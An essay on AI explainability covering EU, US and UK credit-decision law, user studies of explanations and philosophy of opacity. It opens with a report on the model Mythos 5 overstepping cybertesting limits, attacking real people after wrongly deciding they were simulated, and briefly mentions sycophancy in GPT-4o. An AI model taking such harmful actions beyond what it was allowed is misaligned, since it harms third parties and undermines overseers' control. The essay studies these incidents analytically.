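These experiments were behavioural tests that didn't involve reading the model's parameters or activations, though only someone with the full record and the exact model can run them. Anthropic also looked inside the model, with tools that translate activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one of these tools picked up a sign that they were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can invent things. Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions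 most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is odd given what went wrong in July. The edited re-runs seem more persuasive here because they compare what the model did under different conditions.

### The same behaviour without the misconfiguration

If the misconfigured test fully explained the behaviour, the behaviour should not have appeared in a test set up as intended. A separate incident allows roughly this comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had given models internet access on purpose, as part of what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

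Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August the institute could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real. The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. These findings support Anthropic's revised explanation and come from a body with no interest in protecting the company. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other developers' models, so Anthropic's training choices are unlikely to be the whole cause.

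Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one. Many of its training tasks take place in simulated environments, which may have taught models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. But milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, whereas one would expect an increase if training had been rewarding them.

Anthropic identified one decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks designed to be impossible, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. The other had not, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company compared the released model with a branch that started from the same halfway point in training but included a wider range of these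 impossible tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, was 5.2 at the halfway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the branch.

This is a much better test than a rollback, because the two models share half their training and differ mainly in the suspected decision. It is still imperfect, because the branch used more exercises than Anthropic had originally left out and another model did the scoring. The average of 2.8 also means that some biased reasoning remained. The decision probably explains part of the problem.

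Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to establish what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic's own assessment partly answers the first question but answers less of the second.

### When does a reversal confirm the explanation?

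Reversing a decision is a strong test of whether it caused a failure if the organisation reverses only that decision and the failure had been common enough for its absence to be evidence. Of the three language-model cases, Grok's May failure comes closest to meeting these conditions, as far as outsiders can tell. In July xAI reversed more than one decision, and OpenAI reversed a whole update.

Frequency was no obstacle for either company. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, by the count in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Grok was posting in public, so a change in behaviour was obvious within days. Rare failures are much harder to test in this way. If a model oversteps in 9 of 43 runs, the chance of seeing 13 clean runs in a row by luck is

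(34/43)¹³ ≈ 0.05

so 13 clean runs after a change would be reasonable evidence that the change had helped. But Anthropic's July review found only six bad runs among 141,006. At that rate, the same confidence would take about 70,000 clean runs. Those runs covered many models and tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a few quiet months would clearly say very little about whether a model had improved. We can be confident that cutting a test off from the internet prevents such incidents because of how networks work, not because of the record since.

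In the exam case, the question "why did the model respond that way?" could be answered before the reversal, because the formula was short enough to read. In the other three cases, it was still unanswered afterward. This is easy to overlook with GPT-4o, because everyone knows that people like flattery, so the step from thumbs-up ratings to a flattering model seems obvious. That explanation may well be right, but fine-tuning on insecure code had effects that nobody would have guessed from the data.

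The open question about Grok matters in practice because, if Musk was right about the model, deleting the old instructions removed one trigger, and a different prompt might cause a similar failure.

They are even larger for Claude. Anthropic can isolate its tests, but that does not change how a model reasons when a customer deliberately gives it access to real systems. In a simulated version of the incident, designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

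## What explanation can a person affected by a decision demand, and does it help?

When a lender turns someone down, the law in the EU, Britain and the United States usually entitles them to a short account of what counted in the decision. It entitles them to very little about why the lender built or bought the model, and few will ever get an investigation like Anthropic's into Mythos 5. Experiments suggest that explanations often help people understand a system but help them notice its mistakes much less reliably.

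### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people rights when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", give their side of the case, have a person step in, and contest the result. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these rights amounted to a right to an explanation. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), ruling that they do.

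A mobile operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The refusal came from the operator, but the same court had held in 2023 that a computed score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.

CK asked the agency how it had reached its assessment. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. Based on what the agency told her, she should have got the phone. The agency refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

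An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. The agency gave her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided she had already received enough information. When she challenged that decision, a second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency owed her the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

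The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The agency also had to explain why the result it used differed from the one it sent to CK.

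This is a demand for an internal explanation, in outline. The words "actually applied" exclude a merely plausible account of what a sensible credit agency would do. But the CJEU added that a court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a neural network, such a counterfactual is easier to give than an account of the mechanism.

It requires hardly any design explanation. Other parts of the same GDPR article entitle people to know the purposes of the processing and any available information about the source of data they did not supply themselves. But CK could not use the article to find out why the agency thought her age or address should count at all.

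The Vienna court had also worried that the right would be useless if a company could supply false information. The CJEU addressed this by requiring a company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret, or because it contains other people's data, to give it to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person should see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

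A regulator or judge can therefore compare the explanation with the real formula even if the applicant never sees it. They can check it better than most applicants could, but someone has to pursue the dispute that far. CK's dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and when the CJEU ruled, she had been trying for more than five years to enforce a judgment she had already won.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and its uncertain start

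The GDPR right to an account of a decision's logic may not apply if a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence and actually makes the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated.

*Article 86*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out a newer right that covers such cases. A person who considers that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system used for one of the Act's listed high-risk purposes, such as assessing creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone else. The right applies only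 where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so somebody in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

Explaining the system's role means explaining how it was deployed, which is part of a design explanation. The bank would have to say, for example, whether its officers see the score before they read the file and whether they can override it. The main elements of the decision may have nothing to do with the model. If an officer refused a loan because the applicant's employer had just gone bankrupt, the bankruptcy is the main element, and the bank can say so without looking inside the model. But if the officer just followed the score, the main elements will include whatever drove the score, and the bank will need an internal explanation.

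The European consumer organisation BEUC wants people to be told much more. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the law, because otherwise their right to complain to a regulator is of little use. In BEUC's view, the explanation should cover the system's purpose, the data used and how they led to the outcome, and could reveal that the system relied on biased data or that nobody had validated it properly. Article 86 would then include a good deal of design explanation.

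BEUC has some support from the CJEU, which based what CK was entitled to on what she needed to contest the decision. But the article's wording covers one decision and the system's role in it, and only a generous reading would include a duty to report on the quality of the training data. A company is also unlikely to volunteer that it broke the law. BEUC's more modest proposals, such as a deadline and written reasons whenever a company refuses to explain, would be easier to enforce.

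It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act generally began to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. It did not change or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the article has applied since August.

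However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply to anything yet. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose carefully what to postpone and did not postpone this right. The lender's argument seems stronger, since a right that depends on a classification can hardly take effect before the classification does, but no court has decided the point.

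Another amended provision exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installs a credit model in 2026 and leaves its design alone may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

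### American refusal letters

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, so it is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant did not reach its minimum score.

The lender must give the reasons it actually used, even if the applicant wouldn't understand why they matter. The official commentary on the rule gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether the stay was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

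An American refusal letter therefore gives only part of an internal explanation. It lists factors but omits how the model combined them, and it includes no design explanation.

Lenders have some freedom in how they choose the reasons. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. Under the bank's original formula, the refused applicant lost more points for a short credit history than for missed payments, compared with the average applicant.

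Now suppose that applicants who only just passed had, on average, 1.5 years of history and 0.7 missed payments, which gives a score of 0.89. Compared with them, the same applicant, with one year of history and two missed payments, loses

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for credit history, and 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 for missed payments

The main reason has changed from credit history to missed payments, and both answers follow an approved method. The letter would probably mention both factors if there were just two, but if there were fifty and the letter had room for four, the bank's choice of method would determine which four the applicant hears about.

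The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of lenders, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day, and advises consumers' lawyers on how they can still use them in court.

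The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give its principal reasons. It did remove the regulator's explicit warning that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give them. The CJEU had adopted much the same principle less than three months before the withdrawal.

### Britain since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part about automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must give people information about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and have a human intervene if they ask.

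The Act does not define "information about decisions", but the ICO's draft guidance from March 2026, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, gives much of the detail (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The information has to concern the particular decision, so repeating the general description from a privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, a person might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Someone who challenges a decision should normally get a response within a month.

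These are mostly demands for internal explanation, in the category that the ICO's older guidance calls outcome-based. The draft also recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of "key decision points", and says organisations should understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. These recommendations would suit a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions, but a neural network has no decision points of that kind.

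The draft is firmer about understanding, stating that organisations "must" understand either the underlying rules of their system or the factors that have influenced it. The second option matters because a lender can often identify influential factors by testing a model, even when nobody can read its rules.

People in Britain can still request meaningful information about the logic of a significant automated decision, though the judgment in CK's case does not bind British courts. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare that code, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making* (2026).

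### What could a lender with a neural network supply?

If the bank replaced its formula with a large neural network that took in 200 facts about each applicant, it could meet some of these demands in full and others only in part.

| Law | What it requires | Kind of explanation | What the bank could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Internal, in outline | The data used, and changes that would have reversed the result |
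| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Design for the role; internal or neither for the elements | The official procedure, and the loan officer's recorded reasons |
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | Internal, limited to factors | A ranking of factors by a stated method |
| UK law, on the ICO's draft reading | Information about the particular decision | Internal, in outline | The data, the result, and the factors that testing shows to matter |

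The bank could find **counterfactuals** easily. If it picks one realistic alternative value for each of the 200 facts, changing one fact at a time takes 200 runs of the network, two at a time takes 19,900, and three at a time takes 1,313,400. At a thousandth of a second per run, it could check every combination of up to three changes in about 22 minutes. It would then have a great deal of accurate information about how the network behaves near this one application.

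The bank could not state the principles that the network applied. It might find that the applicant would have succeeded with one fewer missed payment, or with a longer history and a different postcode, but these findings describe the network's outputs, not how it computes them. A conscientious bank would tell the applicant this. Summarising the findings as "we give most weight to your payment record" would make the letter read better, but it would be a claim about the mechanism that the bank can't support.

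The bank also can't put all its findings in a letter. If 300 combinations of changes would have reversed the decision, the bank has to choose which to mention, and it will be tempted to cite missed payments and leave out the postcode. An auditor could repeat the search and see what the bank left out, but the applicant couldn't.

The American requirement to give "principal reasons" raises a different problem because it assumes that each factor contributed a separate amount. This is true of the bank's formula, which adds up points, but not of a network in which the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's age, income and 50 other factors. Attribution methods will still rank the factors, and the bank can truthfully say how it calculated the ranking, but there may be no fact about which four reasons were the principal ones.

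Under Article 86, the uncertainty is more about the staff than the model. The bank knows its written guidance on the score, but an officer who saw a low score before opening the file may not know how much it influenced them. The bank's records would be better evidence of that influence. If officers departed from the score in only 12 of 4,000 cases, the bank would struggle to argue that they were making the decisions, and it might have to explain those decisions under the GDPR as automated ones.

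A large language model that reads the whole application and recommends a decision would be even harder to explain, because it has no fixed list of factors and could use anything in the text, including the applicant's name and spelling. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. A counterfactual then has to be about probabilities. If the model recommends refusal in 70 of 100 runs with the missed payments and in 20 of 100 without them, the bank can say that the missed payments made refusal much more likely.

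Small effects take more runs to detect, but the number is affordable. The bank would need about 2,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a different surname lowers the refusal rate from 70% to 66%.

### Do explanations improve understanding?

A truthful explanation may still not help the person who receives it. *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment in which several hundred participants read different kinds of explanation of Facebook's News Feed, the system that selects which posts users see. One kind revealed only that an algorithm was selecting posts. Another described how the algorithm worked, a third gave the reasons for having it, and a fourth described how the company developed and improved it. The second kind is internal explanation, and the third and fourth are forms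 of design explanation.

All the explanations made people more aware of how the system works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less effective at helping people judge whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent, or whether its output was correct, which matters most to someone with a complaint. On this evidence, neither kind of explanation is clearly better for users. But the stakes in a news feed are low, the explanations were general, and nobody was trying to find out why a system had turned them down.

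In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 199 people online different interfaces for learning how a university admissions algorithm made decisions. The interfaces either showed or hid the algorithm's inner workings, and were either static or let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. The researchers then tested how well people understood the algorithm and asked how well they thought they understood it.

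Seeing the inner workings improved understanding, and so did experimenting, which helped more but took longer. This supports the CJEU's suggestion that a person could learn how far different data would have changed the result. A bank could put a tool for such experiments on its website without knowing how its network worked, provided the tool ran the real network. However, an admissions algorithm simple enough to display is much easier to learn than a network with 200 inputs.

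### Trust can rise or fall for the wrong reasons

In the admissions experiment, trust did not depend on the interface or on how well people understood the algorithm. A better explanation may therefore not make people accept a company's decisions.

People who get bad news may respond differently to explanations. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students in an online course who marked one another's work, with software adjusting the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they also received an explanation of how the software calculated it. Trust was low again among those who received still more information, including the original marks. The explanation made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. The study is unusually relevant because the participants' own grades were at stake. It also suggests one reason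 to keep explanations short, as the CJEU requires, though a cynic could object that the shorter explanation only kept people content.

People may also trust an explanation that tells them nothing. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a program that recommended meals. Some of the 30 participants got real explanations, some got sentences that looked like explanations but contained no information, and some got none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study is suggestive at best. But if the effect is real, a survey finding that applicants are satisfied with a bank's letters would not show that the letters explain anything.

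Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction gives people something to check that a fluent, consistent false explanation lacks.

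Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied deliberately false explanations in an experiment where more than 500 people judged whether news headlines were true. A language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) used a task closer to the bank's, in which about 300 people decided on loan applications with an AI system's advice. Some could look at a dashboard of explanations, and others could ask questions about the advice in a chat. People who used the chat understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, and using a large language model to make the conversation more natural made this worse. The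 researchers suspect that people felt they understood the system more deeply than they did.

The participants were in the position of a loan officer, not an applicant. The finding is therefore relevant to the right to human intervention, since a reviewer who trusts the explanation too readily will tend to confirm the decision. The ICO's draft guidance requires that reviewers have the authority to change the outcome and recommends that organisations train them in the system's limitations, but a reviewer who sees no reason to disagree is unlikely to use that authority.

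### Can people use an explanation to contest a decision?

To contest a decision, people need to find something wrong with it. Understanding the model does not always help them do that, and sometimes makes it harder. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people used a model's predictions to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The models all behaved the same way, but only some participants could see the model's formula.

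People who saw a formula with only a few factors were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This is stronger evidence than most of the studies above because it compares understanding and error-spotting on the same task, with large samples and preregistered hypotheses. The participants had no personal knowledge of the apartments, though. An applicant who knows that one of the missed payments was the bank's error is better able to spot the model's mistake, if the explanation reveals that the payment counted.

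A list of the data used may help an appeal more than a description of the logic, because the applicant can recognise false claims in it. In CK's case, the CJEU pointed out that the right to check such data under the GDPR is separate from the right to an explanation.

Explanations and rights of appeal also affect people's sense of fairness in different ways. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people descriptions of automated loan decisions. Explanations made people think the lender had informed them more fairly, and a chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgment. A lender that offers only an explanation shouldn't assume it has met the demand for a fair hearing. However, the study measured opinions about imaginary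 loans, not whether appeals succeeded.

A direct test would give people a mixture of right and wrong refusals, with and without explanations, and compare

(share of wrong refusals that people appeal) − (share of right refusals that people appeal)

Suppose that without explanations people appeal 20% of a bank's wrong refusals and 18% of its correct ones, and that with explanations they appeal 40% and 35%. The bank would get about twice as many appeals, but the gap between the two rates would grow only from 2 points to 5, so people would still appeal correct refusals almost as often as wrong ones. None of these experiments measured that gap, so the claim that explanations help people contest decisions, which the CJEU's reasoning depends on, is plausible but largely untested.

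### What the citizens' juries wanted

The value of an explanation also depends on what people would give up for it. Two citizens' juries in England considered this question in 2019, while the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute were preparing their guidance on explaining AI decisions. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the issues. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

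The jurors chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well anyone could explain them. They considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation. They preferred accuracy to explanation in the two medical cases, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two.

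Their reasons were practical. An explanation could help a rejected job applicant do better next time and help people find and correct bias in the system, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but they had far longer to think than the participants in an online survey. The choice was somewhat artificial because it assumed that better explanations make a system less accurate, which is not always true for simple financial data.

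A refused loan is more like the job application than the stroke. The applicant wants to know what to change and whether the decision was biased. A counterfactual can show what to change, if it concerns something the applicant can change. Checking for bias usually requires comparing many applicants, and even an accurate explanation of one decision does not provide that comparison. The Austrian expert's list of other people's scores would have partly provided it.

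## Is it enough to explain design and deployment?

Knowing why people built and deployed a system may be enough to judge it if it has one settled purpose and a thorough test record. This is not enough for a general-purpose model, because whoever releases it also has to know what it learned in training, much of which nobody chose.

The argument that explaining design and deployment is enough has four premises: somebody judged the system fit for use and had reasons for doing so; a model's rules do not show whether those rules are acceptable; the factors behind a single decision do not show this either; and people can be justified in relying on a process they cannot follow. If all four are true, the refused loan applicant could judge the bank's practice without anybody inspecting its model.

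### Somebody judged the system fit for use

Kroll thinks that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, which means describing a thing in terms that only fit another kind of thing. A machine has no reasons for what it does, but the people who built it and chose to use it do, because they must have decided that it was adequate for some job. If outsiders can't learn those reasons, Kroll blames the power of the people in charge rather than the technology.

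One of Kroll's examples is online advertising. It is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular ad at a given moment, but the company can easily explain that it spends so much on the system because people click on the ads, which makes the company money. Kroll regards the inability to say more as a design choice.

Kroll also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give firm safety guarantees. The engineers start from properties that must always hold, for example that moving a cockpit control moves the correct surface on the wing. They then derive requirements from these properties, such as fitting several actuators in case one fails.

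Kroll accepts that people sometimes apply machine learning to data without asking what the result should capture, and calls this malpractice. A mistake counts as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided the harm. Kroll concedes that almost nobody has worked out how much responsibility is enough.

All this makes it plausible that reasons exist, but they may not be good ones, and they may not cover everything the system does.

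### A model's rules do not show that they are acceptable

Selbst and Barocas retell a case in which Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records of pneumonia patients and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because patients with asthma watched their breathing, went to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died.

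Reading the model exposed the rule, but the readers needed their own knowledge of asthma to see that something was wrong. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, a doctor would not have known how to interpret the link. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people usually rely on intuition to get from describing a rule to judging it, and that intuition is a weak basis for doing so.

People can make up a story for almost any pattern. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, and an executive at the company suggested that they were informed consumers who make active choices. Selbst and Barocas caught themselves doing something similar with the network that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they looked it up, and either version would have sounded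 convincing.

When people can't think of a story that explains a rule, they fall back on a default. The computer scientists whom Selbst and Barocas discuss would discard rules that are obviously wrong and might keep the strange ones. The legal scholars would forbid a strange rule that harms a protected group unless somebody can make sense of it. Neither default involves assessing the rule itself, and much of machine learning's value comes from finding patterns that are strange but true. Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know how the developers arrived at the model.

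This is a good argument that an internal explanation is not sufficient, but a weaker argument that it is unnecessary. Knowing the purpose matters in the pneumonia case, because the asthma rule would be correct in a model meant to predict who will die given the usual treatment. But nobody had decided that asthma should count in a patient's favour, so meeting minutes and specifications would not have mentioned it. The researchers had to read the model to discover that it contained a rule that needed justifying.

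### One decision or the whole practice

A bank that names missed payments in a refusal letter takes for granted that it may judge people by them. Loi and colleagues object that this treats the applicant as purely self-interested, wanting to know what to change but having no views on whether the practice is fair.

The properties that matter most for fairness can also be seen only across many of a model's decisions. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants in one district and 150 of every 1,000 in another. All 200 could receive an accurate letter saying that they would have got the loan with fewer missed payments. None of the letters would show that the bank wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants three times as often in the second district. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the letters would not show that either, because ethnicity is not an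 input to the model.

Loi and colleagues offer a way to justify individual decisions without explaining each one. They borrow it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that if institutions are just and officials apply their rules impartially, the results are just, whatever they are. By analogy, if a model serves an acceptable goal well enough and the bank applies it consistently, each decision is justified, even a refusal to lend to somebody who would have repaid. Perfect prediction is impossible, and even better prediction might require information that the bank should not collect.

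The refused applicant might still ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery, but the person in charge skips the lottery when the head physician's son needs the resource. An exception for one patient is unfair to the rest, and if everyone could have one, there would be no lottery. For the same reason, they want developers who retrain a model to announce the change and show that the improvement justifies the inconsistency.

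Consistency is no defence, however, if the bank recorded another customer's missed payment in the applicant's file.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk reaches a similar view about governments' use of AI by asking whom an explanation empowers. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Reports counted 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. A list of the phrases the tool weighs most heavily would help students avoid them, but it would not help the public decide whether the government should revoke visas this way.

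Pamuk wants officials to justify what the system optimises, how well its developers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. But details of how the model works mostly empower the experts who can interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that sell such tools.

### Relying on what nobody can follow

The last premise comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to check. They call a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. If justified belief required following every step, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of their own simulations.

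Durán and Formanek answer with a version of *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it:

if S's belief in p results from m, and m is reliable, then S is justified in believing p

Here S is a person, p is a claim about the results, and m is the simulation. A reliable process is one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. An espresso machine, an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, illustrates this. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

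They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations of the underlying model, and validation compares the results with the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which asks whether quite different models give the same result. Researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other worked with larger units of population. If both produce the same pattern, it is less likely to be a quirk of either.
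3. The history of successes and failures.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

A bank could collect most of this evidence about a neural network without reading its parameters, and all of it would belong in a good design record. But the argument is somewhat weaker for credit than for simulations. There is little to verify, because a network trained on past borrowers has no independent equations it is supposed to solve. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for trusting the checks themselves, and admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

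A process can be reliable in general and unreliable for the person in front of it. Suppose the bank's network is right about 95% of most applicants but only 60% of recent immigrants, who make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 0.943

so the headline figure falls by less than one percentage point. The bank would notice the problem only if it thought to test that group separately.

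Medicine is the most persuasive example of relying on things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. By contrast, a plausible theory about how to stop breast cancer from returning led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until trials showed that the theory was false. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, the philosopher Alex John London concludes that accuracy backed by empirical evidence matters most in medical AI.

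The replies mostly narrow this conclusion. *“Just” accuracy?* itself argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

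A drug trial measures what happens both to patients who get the drug and to patients who don't, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This weakens the analogy between medicine and lending, because the bank has no direct evidence about its mistakes among the people it refuses. It could get some by lending to a random sample of them, but few banks would want to.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends another kind of explanation that leaves out a system's internals. When a judge gives a light sentence, we accept an explanation such as "the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to help" without asking how the judge's neurons produced the decision. Zerilli thinks this kind of explanation will often be enough to assess an automated decision, provided it matches how the system behaves. That condition is demanding, because someone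 has to test whether the explanation predicts what the system does in other cases.

### What is lost without the mechanism

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should instead build models that people can read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the field developed through tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm, and that most people who use machine learning have never tried to build a readable model. It also reports that Google replaced the official air quality index with a proprietary black-box model from an outside company during the 2018 California wildfires.

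Rudin's position is persuasive for a credit score with named inputs, but Kroll could accept it too. If a readable model would have been as accurate, then choosing an unreadable one was a decision the bank has to justify. Rudin's objection is less useful for language models, because nobody knows how to build a readable model that can hold a conversation.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2019) thinks that opacity damages our ability to give scientific explanations and to detect artefacts, which are results produced by the machinery instead of the thing under study. Creel finds it unsatisfying to treat an opaque system as an instrument and ask only whether it works, as some philosophers recommend. The paper distinguishes three things a person might know: the algorithm, how programmers realised it in code, and how the code ran on particular hardware and data. Knowing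 all three fully may be impossible, but we may be able to learn the part that suits the task.

This also matters outside science, for example if the bank's data contains an artefact. Suppose an old branch never recorded missed payments, so its customers' files all show zero. A model trained on those files would learn to favour anyone whose file resembles theirs. The bank would truthfully state in its design record that the model rewards reliable payers, and the model might score very well in accuracy tests on the same files. To find the fault, someone would have to look at how the model reached its results, or already suspect the branch.

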